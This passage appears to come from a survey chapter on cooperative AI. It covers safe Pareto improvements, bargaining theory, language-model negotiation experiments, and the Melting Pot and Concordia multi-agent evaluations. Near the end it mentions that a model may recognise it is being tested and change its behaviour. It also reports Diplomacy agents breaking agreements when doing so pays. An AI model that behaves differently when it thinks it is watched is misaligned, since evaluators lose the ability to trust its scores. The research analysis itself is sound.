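| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
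| **No army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

By default, both representatives raise an army, because either option with an army beats both options without one. That leaves the top-left corner of the table, which is a game of Chicken with war as the crash. The countries can improve on it as follows:

1. Both tell their representatives not to raise an army.
2. If both representatives demand the desert, each must treat the result as being worth −3, as if it were a war. The other outcomes keep their real values.
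3. The representatives now face the same four pairs of numbers as in the top-left corner, so they should demand or refrain exactly as they would have done with armies.
4. Where they would have gone to war, they now have a dispute without armies. Each country really gets 1 instead of −3, and every other outcome is worth the same as before.

For example, if each representative would have demanded the desert with probability 1/4, as in the equilibrium where both randomise, the chance of war would have been 1/16. Each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

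A country could cheat by raising an army against an unarmed rival. The instructions therefore apply only if the other country has given matching ones. If it has not, the representative raises an army and demands the desert, so a country that cheats can get at most 0.

### What the guarantee requires

Oesterheld and Conitzer's guarantee rests on two assumptions about the representatives:

- They never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play.
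- They play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

One can prove from these assumptions that the new instructions in the Demand Game are a safe Pareto improvement. One can also prove that any safe Pareto improvement can be part of a program equilibrium, as long as the default gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other player could force on it, which is 0 in the Demand Game.

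The first assumption becomes implausible if the representatives can make further commitments or play repeatedly. The second fails if the names of actions matter. Language models, for example, might well treat "invade" differently from "send a diplomat" even when the numbers are the same.

### Surrogate goals

A related idea is to give an agent a surrogate goal, which it protects as if it mattered but whose loss doesn't harm its principal. For example, an agent might treat being shot with a water pistol as slightly worse than being shot with a gun. A threatener would then have reason to use the water pistol instead, and if the threat failed, nobody would get hurt. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. The representatives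 in the Demand Game use the same device when they treat a harmless dispute as a war.

#### Will the other side believe it?

The threatener has to believe that the agent will give in to protect the surrogate. But the principal has a motive to secretly tell its agent to ignore such threats, and a threatener that suspects this will go back to threatening what the principal actually cares about. Special hardware can let outsiders verify which code is running, although Schlegel and Sun note in *Conditional Recall* (2025) that researchers have demonstrated attacks on it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards.

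#### Which improvement?

A game may have several safe Pareto improvements that favour different players, so agreeing on one can become a new bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Their programs first compute the default outcome. If it is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, they play the improvement instead. Otherwise, they keep to the default.

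The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each player is willing to renegotiate at least far enough to secure its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In Chicken, that payoff is 2 each, compared with 0 for a crash. One assumption is that players are certain others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The theorem can't guarantee more than this minimum payoff, so the players may still fail to reach 6 each.

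Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, measured how often safe Pareto improvements exist in random two-player games. They tested 50,000 games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Letting players commit to pay each other made improvements much more common and larger, but tended to make it harder to choose among them. They calculated these results from payoff tables, without training agents to play the games.

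#### More threats?

Making conflict harmless could also encourage threats. In the earlier example, a target that refuses 60% of the time deters threats, because the threatener would average 2.8 by threatening and 3 by not threatening. Suppose the target adopts a surrogate goal, and carrying out a threat against it lowers the threatener's payoff by 0.2 instead of 1. The threatener now makes the threat, because doing so brings an average of 3.28. The target gives in 40% of the time and loses 2 each time, so its average payoff falls from 3 to 2.2 even though no threat does real damage.

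The theorem requires both sides to face the same incentives as before. Here the threatener gained a threat that is less harmful to itself, so this case isn't a counterexample. In the Demand Game, both representatives still treat a clash as being as bad for them as a war. But their principals know that it isn't, and might become more willing to start disputes.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a scheme that replaces a crash in Chicken with a payment that leaves the drivers just as badly off. In their version of the game, each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. The drivers first declare their moves. If both declare that they will stay on course, they must instead swerve and pay 12 each to an outsider, which leaves each with −9. The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance, and the drivers share the price. If the outsider expects each driver to declare "stay" independently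 with probability 1/6, the right is worth $24 \times 1/36$, or about 0.67. The drivers gain whatever happens, but only if the outsider can't influence their declarations and they haven't already made commitments that raise the price.

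## Bargaining over how to share the gains

Two agents that both want to cooperate in the shared prisoner's dilemma have little left to settle, because mutual cooperation is the obvious choice and gives each agent a reward of 3. But many mixed-motive games have several cooperative outcomes, and each agent may prefer a different one. Two companies might both want a joint venture but never start it because each holds out for a larger share of the profit. Agents can fail to solve this bargaining problem even if neither would ever exploit the other.

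### Rules for choosing a deal

The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that the agents could reach by agreement. The disagreement point is what each party receives if bargaining fails. Suppose that both would get 0 without a deal, and that with one they can reach any non-negative payoffs up to the line

$$\frac{u_1}{10} + \frac{u_2}{4} = 1$$

This line is the frontier, where neither agent can gain unless the other loses. Agent 1 can get at most 10 and agent 2 at most 4. Economists have proposed several rules for picking a point on the frontier, with $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the disagreement payoffs:

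| Rule | What it does | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | maximises the product of the gains, $(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)$ | 5 | 2 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | gives each agent the same fraction of its highest possible gain | 5 | 2 |
| **Equal gains** | gives each agent the same gain | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| **Total welfare** | maximises $u_1+u_2$ | 10 | 0 |

The total-welfare deal is worth 10 in all, compared with 5.71 under equal gains, but it gives agent 2 no reason to sign.

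John Nash derived his rule in 1950 from four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the deal lies on the frontier.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, the agents get the same payoff.
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of an agent's payoffs doesn't change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing deals that the agents wouldn't have chosen doesn't change their choice.

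Only the Nash rule satisfies all four conditions. In the example, the first three are enough to find the answer. Measuring agent 1's payoff in units of 10 and agent 2's in units of 4 turns the frontier into $x + y = 1$, which is symmetric between the agents. Symmetry and efficiency then require that each agent get 1/2, which is 5 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2 in the original units. The fourth condition extends the argument to curved frontiers.

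Scale invariance matters for learning agents because designers often choose the scale of rewards arbitrarily. Doubling all of agent 1's rewards would not change the deal the Nash rule picks. The equal-gains rule would now give each agent 3.33, but for agent 1 that is worth 1.67 in the old units, down from 2.86. The total-welfare rule also depends on scale, since tripling agent 2's rewards would make it pick agent 2's favourite deal. The equal-gains and total-welfare rules therefore need some way to compare one agent's payoffs with another's.

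Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected the fourth condition in 1975 and replaced it with a different one. Suppose new options leave agent 1's highest payoff unchanged and let agent 2 get at least as much as before at every payoff for agent 1. Their condition requires that agent 2 not end up worse off, and likewise with the agents swapped. The Nash rule can violate this. For example, if the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 4) to (3, 3) and then to (4, 0), the Nash rule picks (3, 3). If new options then move the corner from (3, 3) to (4, 2.8), the Nash rule picks (4, 2.8), and agent 2 loses 0.2 although its options are no worse at any payoff for agent 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each agent 3.08 after the change.

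The disagreement point also affects the deal. If agent 2 could earn 1 elsewhere in the first example, the Nash rule would give it 2.5 instead of 2 and cut agent 1's payoff to 3.75. If agent 1 could instead reduce agent 2's disagreement payoff to −1, agent 1 would get 6.25 and agent 2 only 1.5. A credible threat can therefore change the terms of a deal even if nobody carries it out.

The Nash rule also has some support as a prediction. In a model Ariel Rubinstein analyzed in 1982, two agents with known payoffs take turns making offers, and each round of delay multiplies their payoffs by $g$. At $g = 0.9$, if agent 1 makes the first offer, the equilibrium deal in the example is about (5.26, 1.89). As the agents become more patient, the deal approaches the Nash solution, (5, 2).

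### When reasonable demands clash

In the shared prisoner's dilemma, with mutual defection as the disagreement point, all of these rules recommend a payoff of 3 for each agent. In the frontier example, they recommend different splits. If agent 1 insists on its Nash share of 5 and agent 2 insists on its equal-gains share of 2.86, then 5/10 + 2.86/4 is about 1.21, more than the limit of 1. The demands can't both be met, so both agents get nothing.

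If each agent had insisted on the rule that the other preferred, they would have demanded 2.86 and 2, which are easily compatible. But a principal has a motive to be convinced by the rule that favours its own side. Equilibrium analysis doesn't single out one division, because every point on the frontier is an equilibrium of this demand game. For instance, if agent 1 is certain to demand 8, agent 2 does best by demanding 0.8.

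Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this kind of conflict normative disagreement and show that it can defeat agents trained to cooperate. Their simplest game is a repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to go to the same concert:

| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
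| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going to the Bach concert together gives the players the higher total payoff, going to Stravinsky together is better for the worse-off player, and tossing a shared coin to choose the concert maximises the Nash product, with average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Neither player gains by going to a different concert from the other, so neither is tempted to defect. In a symmetric version, where the payoffs are (3, 2) for one concert and (2, 3) for the other, every impartial standard would accept the coin toss.

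The researchers also built an asymmetric Coin Game. Players can collect a "cooperation" coin only by reaching it together, while only the player of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement" coin. Always taking the cooperation coin maximises the total reward but benefits one player more. Under a standard that also includes equality, the other player can occasionally take a disagreement coin.

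Stastny and colleagues trained agents with LOLA and with a form of tit-for-tat for Markov games. The tit-for-tat agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen measure of welfare and another that minimises its co-player's reward, and it switches to the second when it detects a defection. The welfare measure was total reward for some of these agents and total reward minus a penalty for inequality for others.

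Agents trained together did well in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated too. In the asymmetric games, separately trained agents did slightly worse if they followed the same standard and much worse if they followed different ones. LOLA agents have no explicit standard, but different runs of the concert game settled on different concerts, and agents from those runs failed to coordinate when paired.

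In the asymmetric Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents' scores depended heavily on how they were paired. On a scale where 0 is complete failure and 1 is the best result by either standard, two total-reward agents from separate runs scored 0.82 and two inequality-averse agents scored 0.95. With one agent of each kind, the score was 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which standard. Presumably each agent's standard favoured itself in the failed pairing and the other agent in the successful one. The agents also mistook some of each other's behaviour for defection and punished it.

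### Accepting more than one standard

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose giving an agent a set of acceptable standards. If its co-player seems to be following another standard in the set, the agent picks again at random from the set instead of punishing. It still punishes behaviour that fits none of the standards. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, letting the inequality-averse agent accept both standards raised the score to 0.69. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common.

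A flexible agent is easy to exploit, however. It ends up following whatever standard an inflexible co-player insists on. If two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert, their principals face these long-run average payoffs:

| | Principal 2 accepts both | Principal 2 insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1 accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Principal 1 insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

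This has the structure of Chicken, so the choice of standards can itself become a commitment race.

Better detection of the other agent's standard wouldn't remove the problem. When two agents play policies from different equilibria, neither can earn more than it would by adopting the other's standard, because an agent can't gain by deviating alone from an equilibrium. Stastny and colleagues conclude that an agent that does better than this against unfamiliar standards must be open to exploitation.

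The experiments assume that each agent knows the other's rewards. The researchers also discarded some runs, including runs of the concert game in which agents trained to maximize total reward learned the equal outcome instead. Discarding them made the standards easier to compare but may make clashes look more common than they would be among all trained agents.

### Private information

Agents often don't know what a deal is worth to the others, and they may have reason to lie about what it is worth to them. In the frontier example, agent 2 gets 2.5 instead of 2 if it can earn 1 elsewhere, so it benefits from claiming that it can, even if it can't.

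In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private information can make some loss unavoidable. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and a single item. Each knows its own valuation but only the probability distribution of the other's. The valuations are independent, every value within each agent's range is possible, and the two ranges overlap. Under these conditions, no trading procedure can have all of the following properties:

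- The item always ends up with whoever values it more.
- Reporting one's valuation honestly is an equilibrium.
- Neither agent expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the trade has to subsidise it.

The theorem covers ordinary haggling as well, because a procedure with honest reports can reproduce the equilibrium outcome of any other procedure.

One way to remove the incentive to lie is to have the buyer pay the valuation the seller reports and the seller receive the valuation the buyer reports. Neither can then improve its own price by lying. But if the buyer values the item at 8 and the seller at 5, the buyer pays 5, the seller receives 8, and someone else has to supply the missing 3. The theorem implies that every other fully efficient scheme that both sides would willingly join also loses money on average.

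Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades don't happen. Suppose a buyer and a seller each value an item at an amount equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In the best equilibrium, they trade only if the buyer values the item at least 0.25 more than the seller does. They complete 56% of the worthwhile trades and realise 84% of the possible gains. No unsubsidised procedure does better in this case.

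If the buyer's lowest possible valuation is above the seller's highest, both will always accept a fixed price between the two. The loss shrinks towards zero as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. In the supply-chain game studied in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), one side has private information, but theory still predicts that rational agents will agree within two rounds whenever there is anything to gain.

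### Learning to negotiate

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, tested whether two agents could learn to bargain over items without knowing how much the other valued them. The agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. They took turns making offers, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest offer. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The number of turns varied at random between 4 and 10, so that neither agent could wait for the last turn and make a take-it-or-leave-it demand.

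Selfish agents learned to compromise when they could see each other's binding offers. They divided the items fairly evenly, and half of their games reached between 81% and 95% of the highest possible joint reward. When they could exchange only strings of arbitrary symbols, they averaged 75%, about the same as the 77% they reached without communication, and their messages contained almost no information. Cao and colleagues suspect the messages didn't help partly because the agents had no memory of earlier games and so couldn't punish a liar.

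Agents that learned from the sum of both rewards used the same symbols well and reached 99%. Typically one agent signalled its values and the other worked out the division. These agents were also easy to exploit. When a selfish agent played with ten partners, one of them cooperative in this way, it obtained 81% of its own maximum reward from the cooperative partner if it couldn't tell the partners apart, and 96% if it could.

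#### Agreements in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need allies to make progress. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. They added a negotiation procedure that simulates the next turn under possible agreements and looks for one with a high Nash product, using each player's estimated chance of winning as the payoff and their estimated chance without a deal as the disagreement point.

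Agents that negotiated binding agreements about exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that did not negotiate. Simple peace agreements gave negotiating agents an advantage of up to 56%. When some agents could break agreements, those that chose their best move on the assumption that their partners would keep to the deal won two to three times as often as agents that always kept agreements.

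Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. One was to stop dealing with any player that had broken an agreement, which reduced the advantage of deviating and sometimes reversed it. The other was to punish the deviator for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximise

$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

where $V_i$ is the agent's own chance of winning, $V_j$ is the deviator's, and $\alpha$ is 1. When most players punished in this way, deviators won less often than the punishers did.

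A more careful deviator, tuned to break agreements only when the immediate benefit was large and the other players had become too weak to retaliate effectively, could still gain a little. It honoured 99.7% to 99.8% of its agreements and won 1.0% to 1.7% more often than the punishing agents. It usually broke the others late in the game, much as ContractSim's customers withheld their final payment. Punishing also hurts the punisher, so agents that kept learning might stop doing it.

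The agents in this experiment all used the same method to estimate everyone's chances, so they could compute the Nash product for a proposed deal. Agents from competing companies might disagree about what each side stands to gain.

### Does a stronger model get a better deal?

Language models bring different negotiating habits to the same task. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations among five models. Every model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 items. Each agent had a private limit, the highest price it should pay or the lowest it should accept. When the two limits allowed a deal, the models captured these average shares of the gain:

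| | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 24.3% | 57.6% |

The split of the gain depended heavily on which models were bargaining. A buyer represented by o3 kept 61.8% of the gain when DeepSeek-V3 was selling, while a buyer represented by Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 11.6% when o3 was selling. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, compared with about twice for the other models, and then made large concessions. Despite its hard bargaining, o3 closed 98.0% of possible deals as a buyer and 95.6% as a seller. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and closed the smallest share of possible deals, 86.4%.

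Weaker models sometimes sold at a loss. For a third of the items, no price could satisfy both sides, yet GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own minimum in 11.5% of these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%.

How well a model bargains depends on more than its size and what it knows about the other side. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger Qwen models got better deals than smaller ones. But *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter agent that, after being trained to negotiate, captured more than twice as much of the gain as far larger models, including GPT-5.4. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found that models could accurately infer what the other side wanted, but that this didn't reliably get them better deals. Opening offers had much more influence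 on the final terms.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had Claude agents buy and sell real belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. Two of the four parallel markets randomly assigned each employee either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus closed about two more deals per person than Haiku, sold the same item for $2.68 more, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was only $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices set by sellers who gave that instruction.

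Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

A follow-up with books, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), again found that the model mattered more than its instructions. It also found that the market's shortcomings came mostly from what agents didn't know about their owners and less from how they traded. After a short conversation, an agent's ranking of pairs of books matched its owner's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

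### What would make the outcome fair?

Under the symmetry condition, two agents in the same position should get the same payoff. The experiments suggest that in practice the division also depends on whose model bargains better, which favours people who can afford the best one. This kind of advantage may not be new, since people already hire lawyers of differing ability. In Bergemann and colleagues' results, more skilled agents completed more deals, but the other side still gained less than it did against weaker agents. With failed negotiations counted as zero, buyers kept about 22% of the possible gain when o3 was the seller and about 46% when DeepSeek-V3 was.

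Giving everyone the same model wouldn't guarantee an equal split either. When o3 negotiated with itself, the seller took 67.7% of the gain, partly because sellers in this experiment named the first price. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 divided the gain almost evenly.

A weaker party may be able to protect itself without being as persuasive as the other side. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) cites a test in which every model was better at resisting requests for resources than at persuading others to give them up. But people can't choose better protection if they don't realise they are getting bad deals, so a marketplace might need to show them how their agent's prices compare with others'.

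Developers could also train agents to moderate their demands. According to *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026), Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how an agent can defend a client without crushing the other party. As with altruistic rewards, a principal would still have reason to prefer an unrestrained agent unless the marketplace required restraint from all agents.

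Alternatively, a marketplace could replace haggling with an agreed rule such as Nash's and compute the price from each side's reported limit. Bargaining skill would then matter less, but the buyer would have reason to understate the most it would pay, and the seller to overstate the least it would accept. Under the conditions of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, the marketplace can't both remove those incentives and complete every worthwhile trade unless it pays a subsidy or makes someone trade at an expected loss.

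## Testing cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together adapt to one another's habits, so a high score in self-play is weak evidence that they would cooperate well with unfamiliar partners. In the game where two agents earn 10 each for choosing the same letter, one training run might settle on A and another on B. Agents from both runs earn 10 each in self-play, but an agent from the first run earns nothing when paired with one from the second.

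Cross-play tests for this by pairing agents from separate training runs. Suppose there are $K$ runs, and $J(i,j)$ is the average return when agents from runs $i$ and $j$ play together. The two scores are

$$\text{self-play} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} J(i,i), \qquad \text{cross-play} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(i,j)$$

If five of ten runs settle on A and five on B, the self-play score is 10 and the cross-play score is about 4.4.

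In a mixed-motive game, an unfamiliar partner may also be hostile. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, unconditional cooperators do as well as tit-for-tat players when each plays against its own kind, but only tit-for-tat limits its losses to a partner that always defects. Du and colleagues conclude that an agent has to reciprocate with like-minded partners and resist exploitation by others, so it must work out whom to trust. One approach they describe is to prepare a policy for each of several types of partner, then classify a new partner by its actions.

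### What a high total can hide

The result of a test also depends on what researchers measure. The main options are:

- Total return: the sum of the agents' returns.
- Equality: how evenly the agents share that total.
- Sustainability: how late in an episode the agents collect their rewards, on average. Agents that strip an orchard early score low.
- Peace: how many agents are in play on average, instead of sitting out after a rival has tagged them.
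- Exploitability: how much an agent loses to a partner trained specifically to take advantage of it.

For equality, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, use a formula based on the Gini coefficient. For $m$ agents with returns $r_1, \dots, r_m$, counting negative returns as 0, it is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |r_i - r_j|}{2m \sum_i r_i}$$

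In a game like Cleanup, where two agents share a river and an orchard, one pair might take turns cleaning the river, while in another pair one agent might do all the cleaning and the other eat all the apples.

| | Returns | Total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taking turns** | 9, 9 | 18 | 1 |
| **One cleans, one eats** | 20, 0 | 20 | 0.5 |

The second pair has the higher total, even though one of its agents gets nothing. An equality of 0.5 is the lowest value a pair can have, since the minimum for $m$ agents is $1/m$, which approaches 0 only in large groups.

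Measuring both total return and equality can still leave a weakness undetected. Two agents that always cooperate score perfectly on both measures when they play each other, but a different partner could easily exploit either one.

### How Melting Pot works

Leibo and colleagues created Melting Pot, a set of standard tests with strangers. They compare the problem to that of a company making self-driving cars, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. A test has five parts:

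1. The environment, called the substrate, consists of a map, its objects and its rules.
2. Researchers train a group of focal agents in the substrate, using any method and as much practice as they like.
3. Melting Pot's designers have separately trained a background population of bots, which the focal agents never meet in training. One bot in Cleanup, for example, cleans only if other players are cleaning.
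4. A scenario puts both groups into the substrate. The focal agents are the majority in "resident" scenarios and the minority in "visitor" scenarios.
5. The focal agents play without further training. Their score is their average return, and the bots' returns don't count.

To make scores comparable, the designers rescale each return $R$ to

$$\frac{R - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

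An agent that moves at random usually gets the worst return, and an "exploiter" trained on the test scenario itself usually gets the best.

Melting Pot originally also included scenarios without bots, in which copies of one agent fill every player slot. These scenarios expose agents that have learned only one job and rely on others to do the rest.

### Early results

The 2021 version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish form and, except in zero-sum games, in a "prosocial" form that learned from the group's shared reward. In Stag Hunt and the concert game Bach or Stravinsky, the prosocial forms of two algorithms did about as well as the selfish forms in self-play, but their scores with strangers were closer to random. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, however, only prosocial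 agents did significantly better than random.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. The algorithm that had come last of the three in 2021 now came first. The researchers mainly attribute this to a component they had added that rescales rewards, so the ranking may reflect such details more than any difference in social skill.

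The rescaled scores can also mislead. In the Coin Game, random play does so badly that every trained agent seems to do well, although none learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the competent bots' way.

### A contest won by hand-written rules

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition on four games: an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, a berry-planting game, a game about claiming territory, and Cleanup. In the final phase, 23 teams' entries faced 51 scenarios that the entrants had not been able to inspect. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline. The winning entry followed rules its designers had written for each game and did no learning.

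Some of these rules helped the winner's agents recognise one another. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* says that in the territory game, they began with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. They treated any neighbour that did something else as an outsider and attacked it if it came within reach. In Cleanup, they lined up along a wall before dividing the work.

The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but the contest score left out the bots' welfare. High-scoring entries often left the bots with low returns. In one episode, two focal agents killed the only bot and then shared the territory. The top two teams also did very well on some substrates and badly on others. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked entries separately on each substrate and used several measures of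 welfare.

A later analysis supports this criticism. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (*Beyond the high score*, 2025) used the organisers' labels for the social skills each scenario required to estimate which skills each entry had. The top entries outperformed the others mainly in scenarios that did not require those skills. Some lower-ranked entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The estimates are rough, because only 7 of the 16 labels were usable and some applied to very few scenarios.

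### Melting Pot since the contest

Several later papers use Melting Pot's games for other purposes. *CoDreamer* (2024) leaves out the test scenarios, so its agents don't face unfamiliar partners, and gives all agents a common reward, which removes the conflict of interest. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses three of the games to check whether agents with different assigned personas behave in recognisably different ways. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) is closer to the original aim, since it studies how agents adapt to new teammates and opponents.

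The highest recent scores leave it unclear how much agents have improved across the whole suite since 2023. In *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026), a new training method scored 100% in Cleanup, in a cooking game and in repeated Bach or Stravinsky, while the best standard method averaged 89.8%. The scale appears to run from the worst to the best of the methods compared, so 100% doesn't mean that the agents have mastered the games or can handle unfamiliar partners. Advantage Alignment earned its high score in Harvest while playing alongside exploiters, but that result covers only one game.

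### Concordia: the same test in words

Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, replaces the grid with text. Each agent reads a description of its situation and writes its next action in ordinary language. An agent playing a village elder, for example, might propose joint patrols to a neighbouring village. A game master, which also runs on a language model, then determines what happens and sends each agent a description of what it can observe.

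Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a 2024 contest with 197 participants, in which 25 teams submitted final agents. It used five kinds of situation:

| Situation | The agents' problem |
|---|---|
| **Pub Coordination** | choosing a pub with friends who have different favourites, when some pubs may be closed |
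| **Haggling** | agreeing on fruit prices |
| **Labor Collective Action** | striking for higher wages or continuing to earn |
| **State Formation** | allying two villages against raiders while satisfying each village's own people |
| **Reality Show** | playing the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, with conversation in between |

Every agent used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, such as the memory and the prompts, so nobody could win by paying for a better model. Teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones with different settings, partners and numbers of players. As in Melting Pot, agents played as both residents and visitors.

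The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding opportunities for mutual gain, which made it harder to win the way the Melting Pot champion had. A language model scored the outcomes. This allows open-ended play, but a score can be wrong if the model misinterprets what happened.

#### Where the agents failed

The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score, to 1, the highest. Only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Results varied widely between scenarios, and in one the average approached 0.9.

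Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills it required. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower for each of these skills a scenario required: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the baseline in persuasion, while the weakest were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Agents also lost track of their goals or made selfish decisions, failures that Smith and colleagues often attribute to the underlying model.

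Several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests the teams had overfitted their code to those scenarios. Gemma 2 is far weaker than current models, so agents built today would probably score higher, but a better model would not by itself stop designers from overfitting.

In the final, the top five agents and the baseline played one another. The agent that had ranked first against the earlier mix of partners came last by Elo rating, and the agent that had ranked fourth won. Three voting methods gave the same winner but placed the former leader fourth instead of last. An agent's rank therefore depended heavily on its partners, even among agents running on the same model.

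Ranking entries against one another also rewards teams for making their rivals do worse, an incentive the games themselves don't contain. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which co-sponsored both contests, published a post in July 2026 called *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*.

### Do the results carry over to deployed systems?

A company choosing an agent wants to know how it will behave with other companies' agents. Test scores may not predict this, partly because simulated incentives are simple. In ContractSim, for example, a breach near the end carried no penalty. A real company has to consider its customers, possible lawsuits and its reputation, so a test that leaves these out could make its agent look worse than it would be in practice.

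Test partners could also be less challenging than those an agent meets after deployment. Melting Pot's bots are unfamiliar to the focal agents, but they behave only in ways that the designers thought of. Even the contest's hidden scenarios seem to have been more like the practice ones than the organisers expected. A deployed agent may meet opponents trained specifically to exploit it, like those Piche and colleagues trained to exploit a larger language model.

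Language models' training data includes discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so good play may come from memorised answers that won't help in an unfamiliar negotiation. Researchers can rename the moves or invent a cover story, but a capable model may still recognise the structure. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour to what the testers appear to want. Its score would then overstate how well it behaves in situations it treats as real.

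Simulations can isolate causes, which field data rarely can. Weis and colleagues could test the role of fixed strategies by removing them from training. The operator of a real market might notice that prices had risen, but couldn't rerun the month with different pricing software.

Other researchers can also repeat simulations and find mistakes. For example, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's challenge to the punishment explanation of high prices began with a replication. Researchers can rarely check real negotiations between companies this way.

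The best argument that findings transfer to new settings is that some mechanisms recur in very different environments. Independent learners drift towards defection in payoff tables, and language models trained for their own reward become greedy when dividing coins. A mechanism that appears in such different settings is more likely to appear in another. Project Deal, in which Anthropic's employees traded real belongings, adds some support from outside simulations, because stronger models got better deals there, as they had in simulated bargaining.

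These arguments support using simulations to learn what can go wrong and why, but give much less support to using a score to predict how often it will go wrong in practice. A bad result is usually more informative than a good one. An agent that can't cooperate with a few simple bots is unlikely to cooperate with a wider range of partners, but an agent may do well because its partners were easy or because it recognised the test.

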